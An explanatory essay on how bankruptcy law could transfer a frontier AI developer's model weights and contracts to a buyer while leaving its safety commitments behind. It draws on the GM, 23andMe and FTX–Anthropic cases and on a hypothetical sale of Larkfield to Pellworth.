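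The US government has been the buyer in a bankruptcy sale. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and 39 days later a new company backed by the Treasury took over its main assets. The government put in nearly $50 billion, received about 60% of the new company and eventually lost roughly $10 billion, according to OPB.

GM's bankruptcy also showed a limit on sales free of old claims. Some of its cars had ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but the public did not learn of this until 2014. The new GM argued that the sale order protected it from lawsuits over the defect. In 2016 a federal appeals court disagreed in many cases, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not given the cars' owners proper notice. An AI developer that hid a flaw in a model might similarly leave its buyer open to lawsuits.

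### What the buyer of a failed developer would get

Suppose Pellworth's offer for Larkfield falls through, and Larkfield files for bankruptcy in February 2028. It owes $6 billion, including $2 billion to Pellworth for computing power. Pellworth now offers $3 billion for the model's weights, the code and the hospital contract.

If nobody bids more, Pellworth will probably get the weights free of the payroll company's lawsuit. It can usually take over the hospital contract, even if the contract forbids a transfer, as long as it shows that it will perform. As in an ordinary purchase of assets, Larkfield's safety promises would not bind it.

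Larkfield's safety staff can leave at any time, and many will have lost most of their savings in Larkfield stock. The judge can allow bonuses to keep important employees, but creditors may prefer to keep the engineers who make the product work. By the time Pellworth takes over, everyone who understands the model's failed safety tests may have left.

The Bankruptcy Code gives privacy promises some protection that safety promises lack. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring customers' personal data, an independent ombudsman must advise the judge on any sale that would break the policy. An ombudsman advised the judge when the DNA-testing company 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data in 2025. More than two dozen states challenged the sale. The buyer, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Congress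 could require a similar adviser for the sale of a frontier model and give that adviser access to the model's test results.

### Who could object

Larkfield's creditors could object that the price is too low. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, could object that the process is unfair. The payroll company could argue that it had too little notice. A campaign group worried about the model's safety would have a harder time getting the court to hear its objection, because Larkfield does not owe it money.

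Regulators have better grounds to act, because bankruptcy does not suspend laws that protect public safety. Larkfield would still have to follow SB 53 while it held the model, and Pellworth would have to follow export controls after buying it. A foreign buyer could also face a national security review. Competition authorities usually have only 15 days for their first review of a bankruptcy sale, half the normal period.

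If OpenAI tried to sell its models in bankruptcy without the Foundation's approval, the Foundation would object, but a judge might allow the sale because bankruptcy law usually overrides shareholders' votes. The company could also ask to abandon the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its powers. If the judge agreed, the Foundation would be entitled to damages, though it is difficult to put a price on losing the right to halt a dangerous release. California's attorney general would probably argue that the company cannot abandon commitments it made to the state to protect a charity, and it is unclear who would win.

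The Foundation would have more power before a bankruptcy filing than after. It appoints the directors who decide whether to file, so it could insist on looking for a careful buyer while the company still had enough cash to wait.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

A bankruptcy court has supervised the sale of a large stake in a frontier developer. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had put about $500 million into Anthropic before it collapsed in November 2022. It held nearly 8% of the company by early 2024, when a Delaware judge allowed it to sell the shares. Some FTX customers objected that their stolen money had paid for the shares, but they agreed to let the sale go ahead and argue over the proceeds later.

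FTX sold about two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest within a few months, raising more than $1.3 billion in total. The largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

FTX's sale of its Anthropic shares changed little at Anthropic, because the shares reportedly carried no voting rights and Anthropic was not bankrupt. Its directors, staff and safety policy stayed the same, and it kept its models' weights. The judge only had to consider whether the price and the process were fair to FTX's creditors. If Anthropic became insolvent, a judge applying much the same rules could approve a new owner for Claude.
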